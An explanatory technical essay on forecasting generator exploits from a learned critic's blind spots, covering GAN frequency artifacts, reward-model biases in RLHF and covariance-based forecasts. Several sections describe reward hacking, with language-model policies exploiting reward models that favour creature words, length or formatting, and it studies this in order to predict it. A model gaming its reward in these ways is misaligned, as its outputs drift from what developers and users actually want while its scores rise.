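# Predicting what a generator will exploit from the blind spots of its learned critic

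## What a critic is, and what counts as forecasting an exploit

In machine learning, a *generator* is a model that produces outputs such as images, text or speech, and a *critic* is a learned function that gives each output a score. Training adjusts the generator so that its outputs score higher. Developers use a critic when nobody can write a formula for what they want, such as "looks like a photograph" or "answers the question well", but a network can learn a rough substitute from examples.

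Because the substitute is rough, its score can diverge from actual quality. An *exploit* is a change in the outputs that raises the critic's score, or leaves it the same, without the improvement the score is meant to measure. Developers mostly find exploits by looking at what a trained generator produces. But the critic often exists before that training starts, so anyone with access can probe it by altering an image or a paragraph in a known way and recording how the score changes. The question is whether these measurements can predict which exploit the generator will learn. Such predictions would be useful because scoring a batch of samples takes far less compute than a training run.

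### One exploit in images, one in text

StyleGAN2, an image generator, produces faces that look like photographs. In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) trained a simple classifier to tell those faces from real ones using only a few numbers that describe the finest texture in each picture. It was right 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprising because StyleGAN2 had trained against a critic that was also trained to tell real images from generated ones. Either that critic was barely sensitive to the difference in texture, or the generator could not produce the right texture regardless of the critic's score. Measuring the critic would have helped predict the flaw only in the first case, and most of the earlier work that Schwarz and colleagues review attributed the flaw to the generator.

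The text example comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and kept climbing in later models. Staff eventually noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". They then compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage nerdiness scored the versions with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, which nobody had intended. The habit also appeared in responses without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because later training reused the model's own outputs.

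### Discriminators, fixed metrics and reward models

A *discriminator* is a critic that learns alongside the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced this arrangement, usually called a GAN, and compared it to counterfeiters working against the police. The generator turns random noise into a sample, the discriminator outputs the probability that a sample came from the real data, and training alternates between improving one and improving the other. The paper proved that if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, the generator eventually reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs one half for every sample. Under those assumptions no exploit remains, but real discriminators have limited capacity, so exploits can remain in practice.

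Forecasting is difficult here because the finished discriminator does not exist before training, so one can only study others of the same design. The discriminator's updates partly offset this difficulty. A trick that raises the score may stop working after the next update, so the defects that last are more likely to be ones that this kind of network can barely detect.

A *fixed metric* stays the same throughout training. Some fixed metrics are formulas, such as the squared difference between each output pixel and a target pixel, and are not strictly learned critics. Others are networks that researchers trained to rate image quality or similarity and then froze. A frozen network is easy to probe in advance, but its flaws remain uncorrected when the generator starts to exploit them.

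A *reward model* is a critic that developers fit to human preferences, and it is the usual critic for language models, where the generator goes by the name *policy*. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe, which takes a language model, replaces its word-predicting output with a single number r, and assumes that the probability of a person choosing response A over response B is

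P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A gap of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of two points about 88%. Fitting adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences in score matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The fit does not record *why* people chose as they did. If the responses they picked were better and also longer, the model can fit their choices well by giving longer responses higher scores. Some developers skip the fitting and ask a language model, called an *LLM judge*, to grade the responses directly, but its grades may also depend on features such as length rather than quality.

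### Two faults that go by the name of blind spot

People use "blind spot" for two different faults in a critic, and they call for different forecasts.

*Insensitivity* means that the score changes little or not at all when real quality changes, so defects of that kind go uncorrected. The generator can also put anything into the part of the output that doesn't affect the score, including information that serves some other purpose. What ends up there depends on things outside the critic, such as the generator's architecture or a second objective in the same training run. Measuring an insensitivity therefore shows where to look for problems but is much less useful for predicting what they will be.

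*Misplaced preference* means that the score rises with a feature that adds no real quality. Because the critic itself rewards the feature, measuring the critic can indicate which way training will push the generator. For example, the Nerdy reward favored creature words, so training on it should produce more of them.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, comes close to this division when it defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting "omissions or artifacts". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) instead classifies exploits by where they happen, placing verbosity and formatting under surface features and blind-spot exploitation under the evaluator. For forecasting, it seems more useful to distinguish whether the score stays flat or rises, since one can test that directly by changing a single feature of the output and holding the rest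 fixed. A critic can easily have both faults. If a reward model doesn't penalize factual errors and rewards length, a policy can raise its score by padding its answers with false statements.

### Spatial frequency

For images, researchers often measure insensitivity by *spatial frequency*, which is how rapidly brightness varies from place to place. Brightness changes slowly across a square that shades smoothly from dark at the left edge to light at the right, so the square has low spatial frequency. A checkerboard of single-pixel squares has high spatial frequency because its brightness flips at every pixel. In a photograph, broad shading and large shapes are low-frequency content, while hair, skin pores and sensor noise are mostly high-frequency.

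The *Fourier transform* makes this exact. It rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each a regular pattern of light and dark stripes with a set number of cycles across the image and down it. It measures how much of a wave the image contains by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and averaging the result. The average is large if the image brightens and darkens in step with the wave. In practice, the transform uses two shifted copies of each wave so that it can detect the stripes wherever they fall. The output is a strength and a position for every wave, and the square of the strength is the wave's *power*. The smooth gradient has most of its power in the handful of waves with the fewest cycles, while the checkerboard, apart from its average brightness, is a single wave.

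That wave is also the fastest possible, because a cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark pixel. This limit of one cycle every two pixels is called the *Nyquist limit*. A row of 1,024 pixels can hold at most 512 cycles, and any faster wave takes the same values on the pixel grid as some slower one.

A full transform has as many entries as the image has pixels, which is too many to compare by eye. The *reduced spectrum* averages the power at each frequency over all directions to give a single curve. Schwarz and colleagues scale its axis from 0, for uniform brightness, to 1, for the single-pixel checkerboard. Vertical stripes one pixel wide fall at about 0.71. The classifier that detected StyleGAN2's faces used only the part of the curve above 0.75. The averaging discards each wave's direction and position, so images with the same reduced spectrum can look very different. Shifting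 all the waves in a portrait at random turns the face into cloudy texture but leaves the curve unchanged.

Squared pixel error, the simplest metric, is much less sensitive to proportional errors in the weak, high-frequency waves that make up an image's fine texture than to those in its broad shading. Summing squared errors over waves gives the same total as summing them over pixels, up to a constant factor. Power in natural images falls steeply with frequency, so suppose a broad-shading wave in a photograph has strength 10 and a fine-texture wave has strength 0.1. If a generator renders both at half strength, the proportional mistake is the same, but the squared error is 25 for the shading and 0.0025 for the texture, which is ten thousand times smaller.

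Schwarz and colleagues found that some generators they trained on pixel error left faint checkerboard artifacts in their images. The artifacts went away when they added a penalty on the logarithm of the reduced spectrum, which measures proportional error. So those networks had been capable of removing the pattern, but pixel error had barely penalized it.

### How a score changes the generator

**Gradients through the critic.** Pixels and sound samples vary continuously, and a neural network critic's score has a slope at every point. Training can compute how the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then pass that information back through the generator to adjust its weights. The generator receives only the slope, not the reasons for the score. Goodfellow and colleagues found that early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude samples with near certainty,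 which flattens the original objective and leaves the generator little to learn from. They switched to another objective with the same ideal end point and a steeper slope at the start.

**Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.** Words are discrete, so there is no slightly brighter version of "goblin" to take a slope from. Instead the policy writes several responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable and the others less so. Most implementations also charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. The charge is a *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability of a response and its old one. With a coefficient β, the policy in effect maximizes

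r − β · log(new probability / old probability).

A response that has become ten times as likely incurs a penalty of about 2.3β. The penalty is therefore large when training makes common a behavior that the starting model almost never showed, unless β is small. Lambert reports that this penalty remains the most popular safeguard as of 2026, but does not consider it a cure, because a learned reward is at best correlated with real usefulness and enough optimization against it will eventually make the model worse.

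**Best-of-N selection**, the simplest method, leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It draws N outputs, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, so an exploit can appear only if it is already among the N. If a feature occurs in 1% of outputs, a pool of 16 contains it about 15% of the time, and a pool of 256 about 92% of the time. Best-of-N outputs typically stay much closer to the starting model's than reinforcement learning outputs do, so a critic that looks safe under selection from a small pool may not be safe to train against.

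### What would count as a forecast

To judge a case, we should know what someone could have measured in the critic beforehand, whether anyone did, what the measurement implied, and what the generator then did.

The goblin case meets most of these criteria. Comparing scores with and without creature words is easy, and the comparison suggests an increase in goblins, which did happen. But OpenAI made the comparison only after people had complained about the model's verbal habits, and it used outputs from the training run itself. More importantly, the investigators knew which words to test because they had seen the outcome. Before training, they would have had to consider every word and turn of phrase. The same reward surely favored some other words that never spread, and without knowing how many, it is hard to say how useful a figure like 76.2% would have been as a warning. The comparison is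 therefore good evidence about what caused the goblins but rather weak evidence that anyone could have predicted them.

Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, call an explanation of this kind a postdiction. They object that data that suggested a hypothesis cannot also test it, and that people who know a result tend to believe they would have expected it. Vague predictions make the problem worse because nearly any result can be made to fit. For example, images with too much fine texture would seem to confirm the prediction that "the discriminator is weak at high frequencies", but so would images with too little. A usable forecast has to name the feature and the direction, and preferably the size.

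Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow the stricter standard in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. Before the first training run, they computed every main forecast, fixed the analysis plan and decided which predictions would count. They labeled anything they thought of later as exploratory. They also applied their formula to older runs whose results they already knew, and they call that test retrospective even though it involved no adjustable parameters.

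The date of a prediction probably matters less than how much freedom the researcher had in making it. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration, the practice of registering an analysis plan before seeing the results, is not necessary for valid statistical inference. Nosek and colleagues themselves concede that experimental evidence for its benefits was still limited when they wrote. A calculation with nothing left to adjust is hard to bias towards a known answer, whenever someone performs it, although a researcher who knows the answer can still choose which calculation to report. A fixed plan is the most convincing way to show that the researcher had little freedom. If one group publishes a critic's weakness and another group's generator later exploits it, the measurement deserves credit even though nobody registered a forecast, because the later result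 could not have influenced it.

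## How a critic's response moves the generator

Predicting how far training will move a feature requires knowing both how the critic's score responds to the feature and how readily the generator varies it. If the generator hardly ever varies a feature, training may barely move it, at least at first, however much the critic favors it.

### Distributions that a critic cannot tell apart

The simplest case is a critic that does not respond to some differences at all. Suppose that a generator produces single numbers and that the critic can only compute scores of the form a + bx + cx². The average score is a + b·E[x] + c·E[x²], where E is the average over many samples, so it depends only on the mean and the variance. Let the real data be spread evenly between −√3 and √3, which gives them a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A generator that outputs −1 half of the time and 1 the other half has the same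 mean and variance. The real and generated data therefore receive the same average score for any a, b and c, although their histograms clearly differ.

A critic's *null space* is the set of changes that leave its score unchanged. Swapping the even spread for the coin flip is one such change. A critic with an extra term in x⁴ could detect the swap, because the average of x⁴ is 1.8 for the even spread and 1 for the coin flip.

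*Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning* (Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri, 2017) proves a general version of this. If the discriminator's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, a generator is optimal for the GAN objective exactly when every feature has the same average over its outputs as over the real data. This holds for a family of objectives, so switching between them does not shrink the null space. The last layer of a neural network also computes a weighted sum of features, but training can adjust the earlier layers that compute those features. The generator then has to match the average of every feature those layers could compute.

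That leaves a smaller null space, and sometimes an empty one. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), it is empty if weighted sums of the functions that the network can represent come arbitrarily close to every bounded continuous function. But a difference that the discriminator could detect may still change its score very little. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) considered a generator that only repeats a fixed set of memorized samples. They proved that a discriminator with p parameters can separate it from the real distribution by at most ε in average score once the set has p/ε² samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. More training data does not help, because the discriminator's size sets the limit.

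With 10 million parameters and an ε of 0.1, however, the formula gives a billion samples, while CelebA, a dataset of faces that Arora and colleagues used, has about 200,000. The theorem shows that a discriminator can miss a lack of diversity, but it gives no reason to expect the discriminator to miss a generator that produces only a few thousand different faces.

A network's null space can also be larger in practice than in theory. Li and Dou (2020), in *Making Method of Moments Great Again?*, observed that early in training the discriminator mostly pushes the generator to match simple averages of the data, such as means and variances. A large network may therefore behave much like the critic in the example at first.

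Whether a null space does any harm depends on what the generator can produce. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) analyzes a quadratic discriminator, normally distributed data and a generator that can only stretch, mix and shift normally distributed noise. A normal distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances, so matching these reproduces the data distribution exactly, and training converges to that match if it starts close enough. The null space still contains many other distributions, but this generator cannot produce them. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) uses the same idea to design discriminators that only need to separate the distributions their generator can produce.

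Farnia and Tse (2018), in *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs*, describe the general case geometrically. If sums and multiples of discriminators are also discriminators, training minimizes the distance between the generator's distribution and the set of distributions that share the data's averages. When the generator can produce several members of that set, the objective ranks them equally, so knowing the critic is not enough to predict which one training will reach. When it can produce none, the result depends on the choice of objective. For one common objective, *The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs* (2018) finds that the best solution combines matching averages with maximum likelihood, the standard method of making the observed data as probable as possible.

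### From the critic's slope to a change in the image

Where the critic does respond, calculus gives how much one small training step changes the generator. Let a generator turn random noise z into an image g(z), let D be the critic's score, and let f be any smooth feature of an image, such as its contrast.

1. The critic's gradient, ∇D, is the slope of its score in each pixel.
2. The generator's *Jacobian*, J(z), gives the rate at which each pixel of g(z) changes with each of the generator's weights. Multiplying ∇D by the transpose of J turns a slope in pixels into a slope in weights. Training averages this slope over many noise inputs z′ and moves the weights by a step size η times the result.
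3. The new weights change the image for input z by J(z) times the change in the weights.
4. The feature changes by its own gradient, ∇f, times the change in the image.

Putting the steps together, and averaging over independent inputs z and z′, gives

change in the mean of f ≈ η · E[ ∇f(z)ᵀ · K(z, z′) · ∇D(z′) ], where K(z, z′) = J(z) J(z′)ᵀ.

Here ∇f(z) and ∇D(z′) are the gradients at the images g(z) and g(z′). K is the generator's *kernel*, which measures how readily the generator varies its outputs. For example, suppose a generator has just two weights. Raising the first by one unit changes the shading by 1, and raising the second by one unit changes the texture by only 0.1. If the critic's slope is 1 for shading and 10 for texture, the shading changes by η and the texture by 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 × η = 0.1η. Shading therefore changes ten times as much as texture, even though the critic is ten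 times as sensitive to texture. This is because the factor of 0.1 applies twice, once when the critic's slope changes the weight and again when the weight changes the image.

For the texture flaw in StyleGAN2's faces, the two possible explanations correspond to a small ∇D and a small K.

The kernel also links different pixels and different images, because the same weights produce all of them. A feature can therefore change even if it has no effect on the critic's score, as long as the weights that control it also control something the critic rewards.

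### What the theory of very wide networks adds

The formula holds only for one small step, because that step changes both K and ∇D. *Neural tangent kernel* theory deals with this by considering networks with infinitely wide layers. For standard architectures, the kernel of such a network stays constant throughout training and depends only on the architecture and how the weights are initialized, so one can compute it beforehand.

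In *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2022) applied this theory to both networks in a GAN. For the generator, they derived a continuous-time version of the first three steps above. The generator receives only the slopes of the discriminator's scores. The discriminator trains on a finite set of real and generated images, and if it could be any function, its scores at those points would not determine its slopes there. Franceschi and colleagues showed that the discriminator's kernel determines how its scores extend beyond the training points, which makes the slopes well defined.

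They also analyzed a simple objective, in which the discriminator maximizes the gap between the average scores of real and generated images. If the discriminator restarts from zero before every generator step, the generator in effect minimizes a distance called the *maximum mean discrepancy*. This distance splits the difference between real and generated images into separate patterns, squares the difference in each, and weights it by how strongly the discriminator's kernel responds to that pattern. Patterns with weights near zero are almost in the null space, so in principle one could list a discriminator's weak spots from its architecture and the data, without training it.

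Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change as they learn. Franceschi and colleagues found that finite discriminators with three hidden layers behaved much like infinitely wide ones on one- and two-dimensional data. But in their main tests of GAN training, they moved the generated points directly along the discriminator's slopes, which leaves out the generator's kernel. The tests therefore support their account of the discriminator, but not the part of the formula that involves the generator's kernel.

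In *When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs*, Cao, So and colleagues (2026) studied networks that solve differential equations by training against a discriminator that compares the solution's errors with zero. Using the same assumption of very wide networks, they split the errors into patterns that the generator's kernel does not mix. Each pattern changes at a rate λ·γ, where λ is the kernel's strength for that pattern and γ is the push from the discriminator. An error persists if λ or γ is close to zero.

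### From a reward to a change in the text

For a language model, the calculation uses the probabilities of whole responses instead of pixels. Take a single prompt, and let r be the reward for each response. An idealized update multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For small η, e^(ηr) is about 1 + ηr, so the new mean of a feature f is

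(E[f] + η·E[f·r]) / (1 + η·E[r]) ≈ E[f] + η·(E[f·r] − E[f]·E[r]).

The last bracket is the *covariance* of f and r, or Cov(f, r). It is positive when responses with more of the feature than average also tend to score above average. One small update thus moves the mean of f by η·Cov(f, r). Wang and colleagues base their forecasts on this, calculating the covariance for each prompt and then averaging. Pooling all the prompts would be misleading, because some questions call for longer answers and may also receive lower scores whatever the answer.

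The same covariance appears if training runs all the way to its optimum. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(starting probability) · e^(r/β).

If developers change the reward by a small amount Δr, the new optimum multiplies each probability by a further e^(Δr/β). This is the earlier calculation with 1/β in place of η, so the mean of f changes by Cov(f, Δr)/β, where the covariance is over responses from the old optimum.

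Wang and colleagues connect the two results by modeling a policy that moves gradually toward the optimum. After t steps, the change in f is approximately

Cov(f, Δr) · (1 − e^(−ηβt)) / β.

The shift in a feature f grows like ηt·Cov(f, Δr) at first and levels off at Cov(f, Δr)/β. In this model, the KL penalty limits how far the feature eventually moves but doesn't affect its initial speed.

These formulas treat each response's probability as separately adjustable. In a real language model, the probabilities all depend on the same weights, so making one response more likely also affects similar ones. Something like the image generator's kernel matters here too, but the covariance leaves it out.

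The covariance depends on the policy's current behavior. It cannot exceed the standard deviation of the feature times that of the reward, so if a feature varies little across the policy's responses, its average will at first change little. If the feature is the reward itself, the covariance is Cov(r, r), the variance of the reward. A policy will therefore learn slowly from a reward model that gives similar scores to all its responses, even if the model ranks them perfectly.

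In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a related limit for language models trained with exact gradients. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes the minimum time ten times as long. They also built a reward model that ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them very similar scores. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly with this reward model than with less accurate ones, which ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly.

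In further experiments with public reward models, the reward model that produced the most real improvement depended on the policy. This makes it harder to forecast exploits by testing a reward model in isolation, because the same preferences can affect different policies differently.

### Headers, a rare phrase and length

The *weight* of a feature is the average drop in a reward model's score when someone deletes that feature from a response and keeps the rest. If the reward is a sum of the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight per unit, then a feature's covariance with the reward is the sum, over all features including itself, of its covariance with each feature times that feature's weight. The weights correspond to the critic's gradient, and the covariances between features correspond to the generator's kernel.

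Suppose that a reward model gives headers a weight of 1, a rare phrase a weight of 3 and length a weight of 0. Headers have a variance of 1. The phrase appears in about 1% of responses, so its variance is 0.01, and it is unrelated to headers and length. Responses with more headers tend to be longer, with a covariance of 0.8.

| Feature | Price | Relevant variation in the policy's responses | Change, in units of η |
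|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | 1 | Variance of 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Rare phrase | 3 | Variance of 0.01 | 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 |
| Length | 0 | Covariance of 0.8 with headers | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |

Headers change the most during training, length changes nearly as much, and the phrase hardly changes, even though the reward model directly rewards the phrase most and length least. A developer who tested this reward model by padding responses with extra words would correctly conclude that it does not reward length, but the policy's responses would still get longer. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, direct reward was also worst at predicting changes in length.

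### Where first-order reasoning fails

During long training, the rare phrase spreads slowly only at the start. Under the idealized update, its odds grow by a factor of e³, or about 20, each time the steps add up to 1. If the phrase starts in 1% of responses, the first-order forecast for that point is 4%, but the exact answer is 17%. By the time the steps add up to 1.5, the phrase appears in almost half of all responses. As it spreads, its variance rises from 0.01 to a maximum of 0.25, so its covariance with the reward becomes 25 times as large as the initial samples suggested. The variance then shrinks as the phrase becomes nearly universal.

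A KL penalty limits this growth, but the limit depends strongly on the penalty's coefficient, β. At the optimum, the phrase appears in 17% of responses if β is 1 and in 80% if β is 0.5.

The combined effect of two features on a critic's score may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Wang and colleagues measured this on 18,537 responses that contained list markers as well as headers or bold text. Deleting the headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting the list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum. Either kind of formatting seems to earn much of the reward by itself, so testing them one at a time understates the effect of formatting. A feature's covariance with the full reward includes such interactions as they occur in the current responses, but it becomes outdated once the policy combines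 the features differently.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem of a critic that is itself learning to two numbers. All the real data lie at 0, the generator always outputs the same number θ, and the discriminator scores any input x as s·x. Suppose that θ starts at 1 and s at 0. The discriminator learns to give lower numbers higher scores, so s becomes negative and θ falls. But s keeps getting more negative as long as θ is above 0, so it is most negative when θ reaches 0, the correct value. θ therefore continues past 0 to −1, where the process reverses.

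With infinitely small steps, θ² + s² stays constant, so θ and s circle the correct solution forever. If both networks take finite steps at the same time, they spiral outward at any learning rate. In both cases, the discriminator's slope correctly predicts the generator's next move, but extending that prediction would wrongly imply that θ keeps moving in one direction forever.

Mescheder and colleagues proved that penalizing the discriminator's slope on real data makes training converge if it starts near the solution. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested this penalty on data with 1,000 kinds of image, and training diverged until they also penalized the slope on generated images. With both penalties, a generator trained on the original GAN objective still missed 307 of the kinds. A generator trained on an objective that scores each generated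 image relative to a real one produced all 1,000, using the same small networks. So the discriminator's architecture alone did not determine which defects remained.

The balance of training between the two networks also matters. On one differential equation, Cao and colleagues tried ratios of generator to discriminator updates from 1,000:1 to 1:1,000, and errors were lowest in between. A discriminator trained too little gives unreliable slopes, while one trained too much can give slopes too weak to be useful.

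## GAN images and the frequencies the discriminator corrects poorly

The wrong texture in StyleGAN2's faces is one example of a common flaw. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) compared photographs with the output of several image generators. Power kept falling up to the highest frequencies in the photographs, but in the generated images it leveled off at a value that depended on the model. Such images can still look real, because the highest frequencies hold very little of a picture's power.

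Researchers then disagreed about whether the discriminator or the generator caused these errors. A weak discriminator cannot be the only possible cause, since the 2019 paper's detector also worked on images from VQ-VAE2, a model that learns without a discriminator. VQ-VAE2 trains on pixel error, which barely penalizes mistakes in low-amplitude frequencies.

### Upsampling in the generator

A typical generator starts with a small grid of numbers and repeatedly doubles its width and height until the grid is the size of the image. Each doubling, or *upsampling*, creates empty positions. The generator fills them either with copies or averages of neighboring values (*interpolation*) or with zeros (*zero insertion*). It then applies *convolutions*, small learned filters that replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it.

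Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, attributed the wrong spectra to this step. Zero insertion turns a row of pixels with the constant value 5 into 5, 0, 5, 0, which is a constant 2.5 plus an equally strong wave that changes sign at every pixel, the highest frequency the row can hold. It does the same to every other wave in the row, copying the whole spectrum into the new, higher frequencies, and the filters that follow have to remove the copy. Whatever they leave can show up as a checkerboard pattern. Interpolation gives 5, 5, 5, 5, with no unwanted wave, but it also weakens real fine detail.

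Durall and colleagues tested this on a network that learned to restore photographs from half-size copies, using pixel error and no discriminator. Zero insertion produced too much power at high frequencies, and interpolation produced too little. They then added a penalty on errors in the spectrum. Networks with one or three layers of 3×3 filters after upsampling still could not correct these errors, but three layers of 5×5 filters removed most of them. The same penalty and larger filters also brought the average spectra of several GANs close to those of real faces.

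Upsampling can thus cause the error, but a generator with large enough filters can remove it if the training objective penalizes it. The remaining question is why the discriminator does not penalize it.

In *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, Jung and Keuper (2020) gave two early GANs, DCGAN and LSGAN, the larger filters without the penalty, so only the ordinary discriminator could correct the spectrum. The average spectrum of the generated images moved closer to the real one, but a classifier that used only the reduced spectrum became better at detecting those images. Its accuracy rose from about 83% to 92% for DCGAN and from 86% to 98% for LSGAN. Matching the average is evidently not enough to avoid detection, because the spectra of real photographs vary a great deal from one picture to the next.

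Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, trained three GANs on 128-pixel images of faces, with 13 versions of each that differed only in the last upsampling step. A grid 64 values wide cannot hold more than 32 cycles, so the highest frequencies of a 128-pixel image can arise only after that step doubles the width. All 15 generators that used zero insertion there had the wrong power at high frequencies. Of the 24 that used interpolation, 22 followed the spectrum of real images reasonably well, judged by eye from the plotted curves.

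Chandrasegaran and colleagues concluded that the flaw is not inherent in GANs. Their results also suggest that the discriminator corrects high frequencies weakly. They used the same discriminator architecture throughout, and within each of the three GANs they changed the last upsampling step but kept the training objective fixed. If the discriminator had corrected high frequencies strongly, the different generators should have ended up with similar spectra. Some generators with zero insertion had three blocks of 5×5 filters after it, which is about what Durall and colleagues needed to remove the artifacts with a spectral penalty. The artifacts remained when these generators trained against only the discriminator.

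This is what we would expect if the discriminator is insensitive to high frequencies. Someone who had measured only the discriminator might have predicted errors at those frequencies, but not whether the images would have too much or too little power there.

### A bias against high frequencies

Photographs contain little high-frequency power, so a GAN might learn high frequencies badly just because it has little to learn from. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal (2022), in *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested this by swapping the high and low frequencies of whole datasets. They multiplied each image by a checkerboard of +1 and −1, which turns broad shading into fine pixel-to-pixel variation and vice versa. No information is lost, since repeating the multiplication restores the original image.

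They undid the swap and then compared the results by *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), a standard measure of how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, where lower is better. On faces, StyleGAN2's FID rose from 6.1 on the ordinary dataset to 343.6 on the swapped one, and the FID of an older model, WGAN-GP, rose from 21.0 to 328.7. The FID of Progressive GAN, StyleGAN's predecessor, rose much less, from 8.7 to 23.1. A scarcity of high-frequency content cannot explain these failures, because most of the power in the swapped images was at high frequencies.

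Khayatkhoei and Elgammal attributed the bias to the generator's small filters. A 3×3 filter has only nine weights, so on a large grid it cannot change one frequency without also changing its neighbors. For a filter k values wide on a grid d values wide, they derived the correlation between two diagonally adjacent frequencies as

sin²(πk/d) / (k² · sin²(π/d)).

With k = 3, this is about 0.65 on an 8-pixel grid and 0.998 on a 128-pixel grid. Every layer can help shape the low frequencies, including the early layers with small grids, but only the last layers can fully control the high frequencies, and their filters are the least flexible.

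But the experiment does not isolate the generator, because the discriminator also trained on swapped images. The large gap between Progressive GAN and StyleGAN2 also suggests that details of the architecture matter at least as much as filter size. Part of the gap may come from upsampling: Progressive GAN copies the nearest value, while StyleGAN2 averages neighbors, which suppresses fine detail more strongly.

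### Downsampling in the discriminator

A discriminator does roughly the reverse of what a generator does, repeatedly halving the width and height of its grid until it can output a single score. In *SSD-GAN*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) argued that this *downsampling* discards the detail that the generator gets wrong. They altered the strength of various high-frequency bands in 1,000 real images and gave the results to StyleGAN's trained discriminator. Its average score hardly changed unless they altered a wide range of frequencies at once.

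This is a direct measurement of a critic's insensitivity, but Chen and colleagues made it after training, to explain a flaw they already knew about. They identified two ways downsampling can cause the insensitivity. Some discriminators, including StyleGAN's, blur the grid before each halving, which removes the finest waves. Others skip the blur, which causes *aliasing*, where waves too fast for the smaller grid take on the same values as slower ones. In the extreme case, averaging a single-pixel checkerboard over 2×2 blocks gives uniform gray.

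But a discriminator usually applies filters before it first halves the image's resolution. A filter that matches the checkerboard pattern, followed by the usual step of setting negative values to zero, produces positive values wherever the pattern occurs, and averaging does not erase these values. Downsampling therefore makes fine detail harder to use, but not necessarily undetectable.

In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained a GAN to reproduce one 16×16 checkerboard, and it failed. It succeeded when they gave the discriminator a second classifier that used only the reduced spectrum. The generator was the same both times, so it must have been able to draw the pattern.

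On real datasets, the added classifier lowered StyleGAN's FID on faces from 4.40 to 4.06, and the FID of SNGAN, a smaller model, on bedrooms from 25.87 to 15.17. The spectra also improved, but the very highest frequencies stayed wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that compression had left little information at those frequencies in the real images.

Another of their experiments counts against the idea that lost information is the main problem. They replaced SNGAN's downsampling with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine parts and keeps both, so the discriminator lost no information at this step. Yet FID on bedrooms rose from 25.87 to 148.05. They guess that the extra detail included noise that made it harder to learn what the images depicted.

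### How measurements of similar discriminators can disagree

Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, concluded the opposite, that discriminators pay too much attention to high frequencies. They tested an SNGAN discriminator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs 32 pixels wide, by replacing the high frequencies of a real photograph with those of either another real photograph or a generated image. The generated image's frequencies consistently lowered the score more. In some examples, the discriminator gave a photograph's high frequencies alone the same score as the whole photograph.

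Their explanation was that the discriminator relies on fine detail as a shortcut, which hinders the generator from learning broad shapes. They proposed two remedies. *High-frequency filtering* removes fine detail from both real and generated images before the discriminator scores them. *High-frequency confusion* gives the generated images the fine detail of real ones. On faces, filtering lowered SNGAN's FID from 12.46 to 7.17, and confusion lowered it to 10.43.

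A further test leaves little doubt that this discriminator could detect high frequencies. When Li and colleagues removed all frequencies above 12 cycles per image from the generated images only, FID on CIFAR-10 rose from about 20 to 350. The discriminator could presumably reject every generated image for its missing detail, which the generator had no way to restore.

One group found a discriminator nearly insensitive to high frequencies and another found one highly sensitive to them, partly because the two groups define the term differently. In their examples, Li and colleagues counted anything above 10 cycles per image as high. In a 32-pixel photograph, that cutoff is about 0.44 on the scale where 1 is the single-pixel checkerboard, and the frequencies above it include the outlines of objects. In a 1,024-pixel portrait like those StyleGAN produces, 10 cycles across the image is the scale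 of an eye or a mouth.

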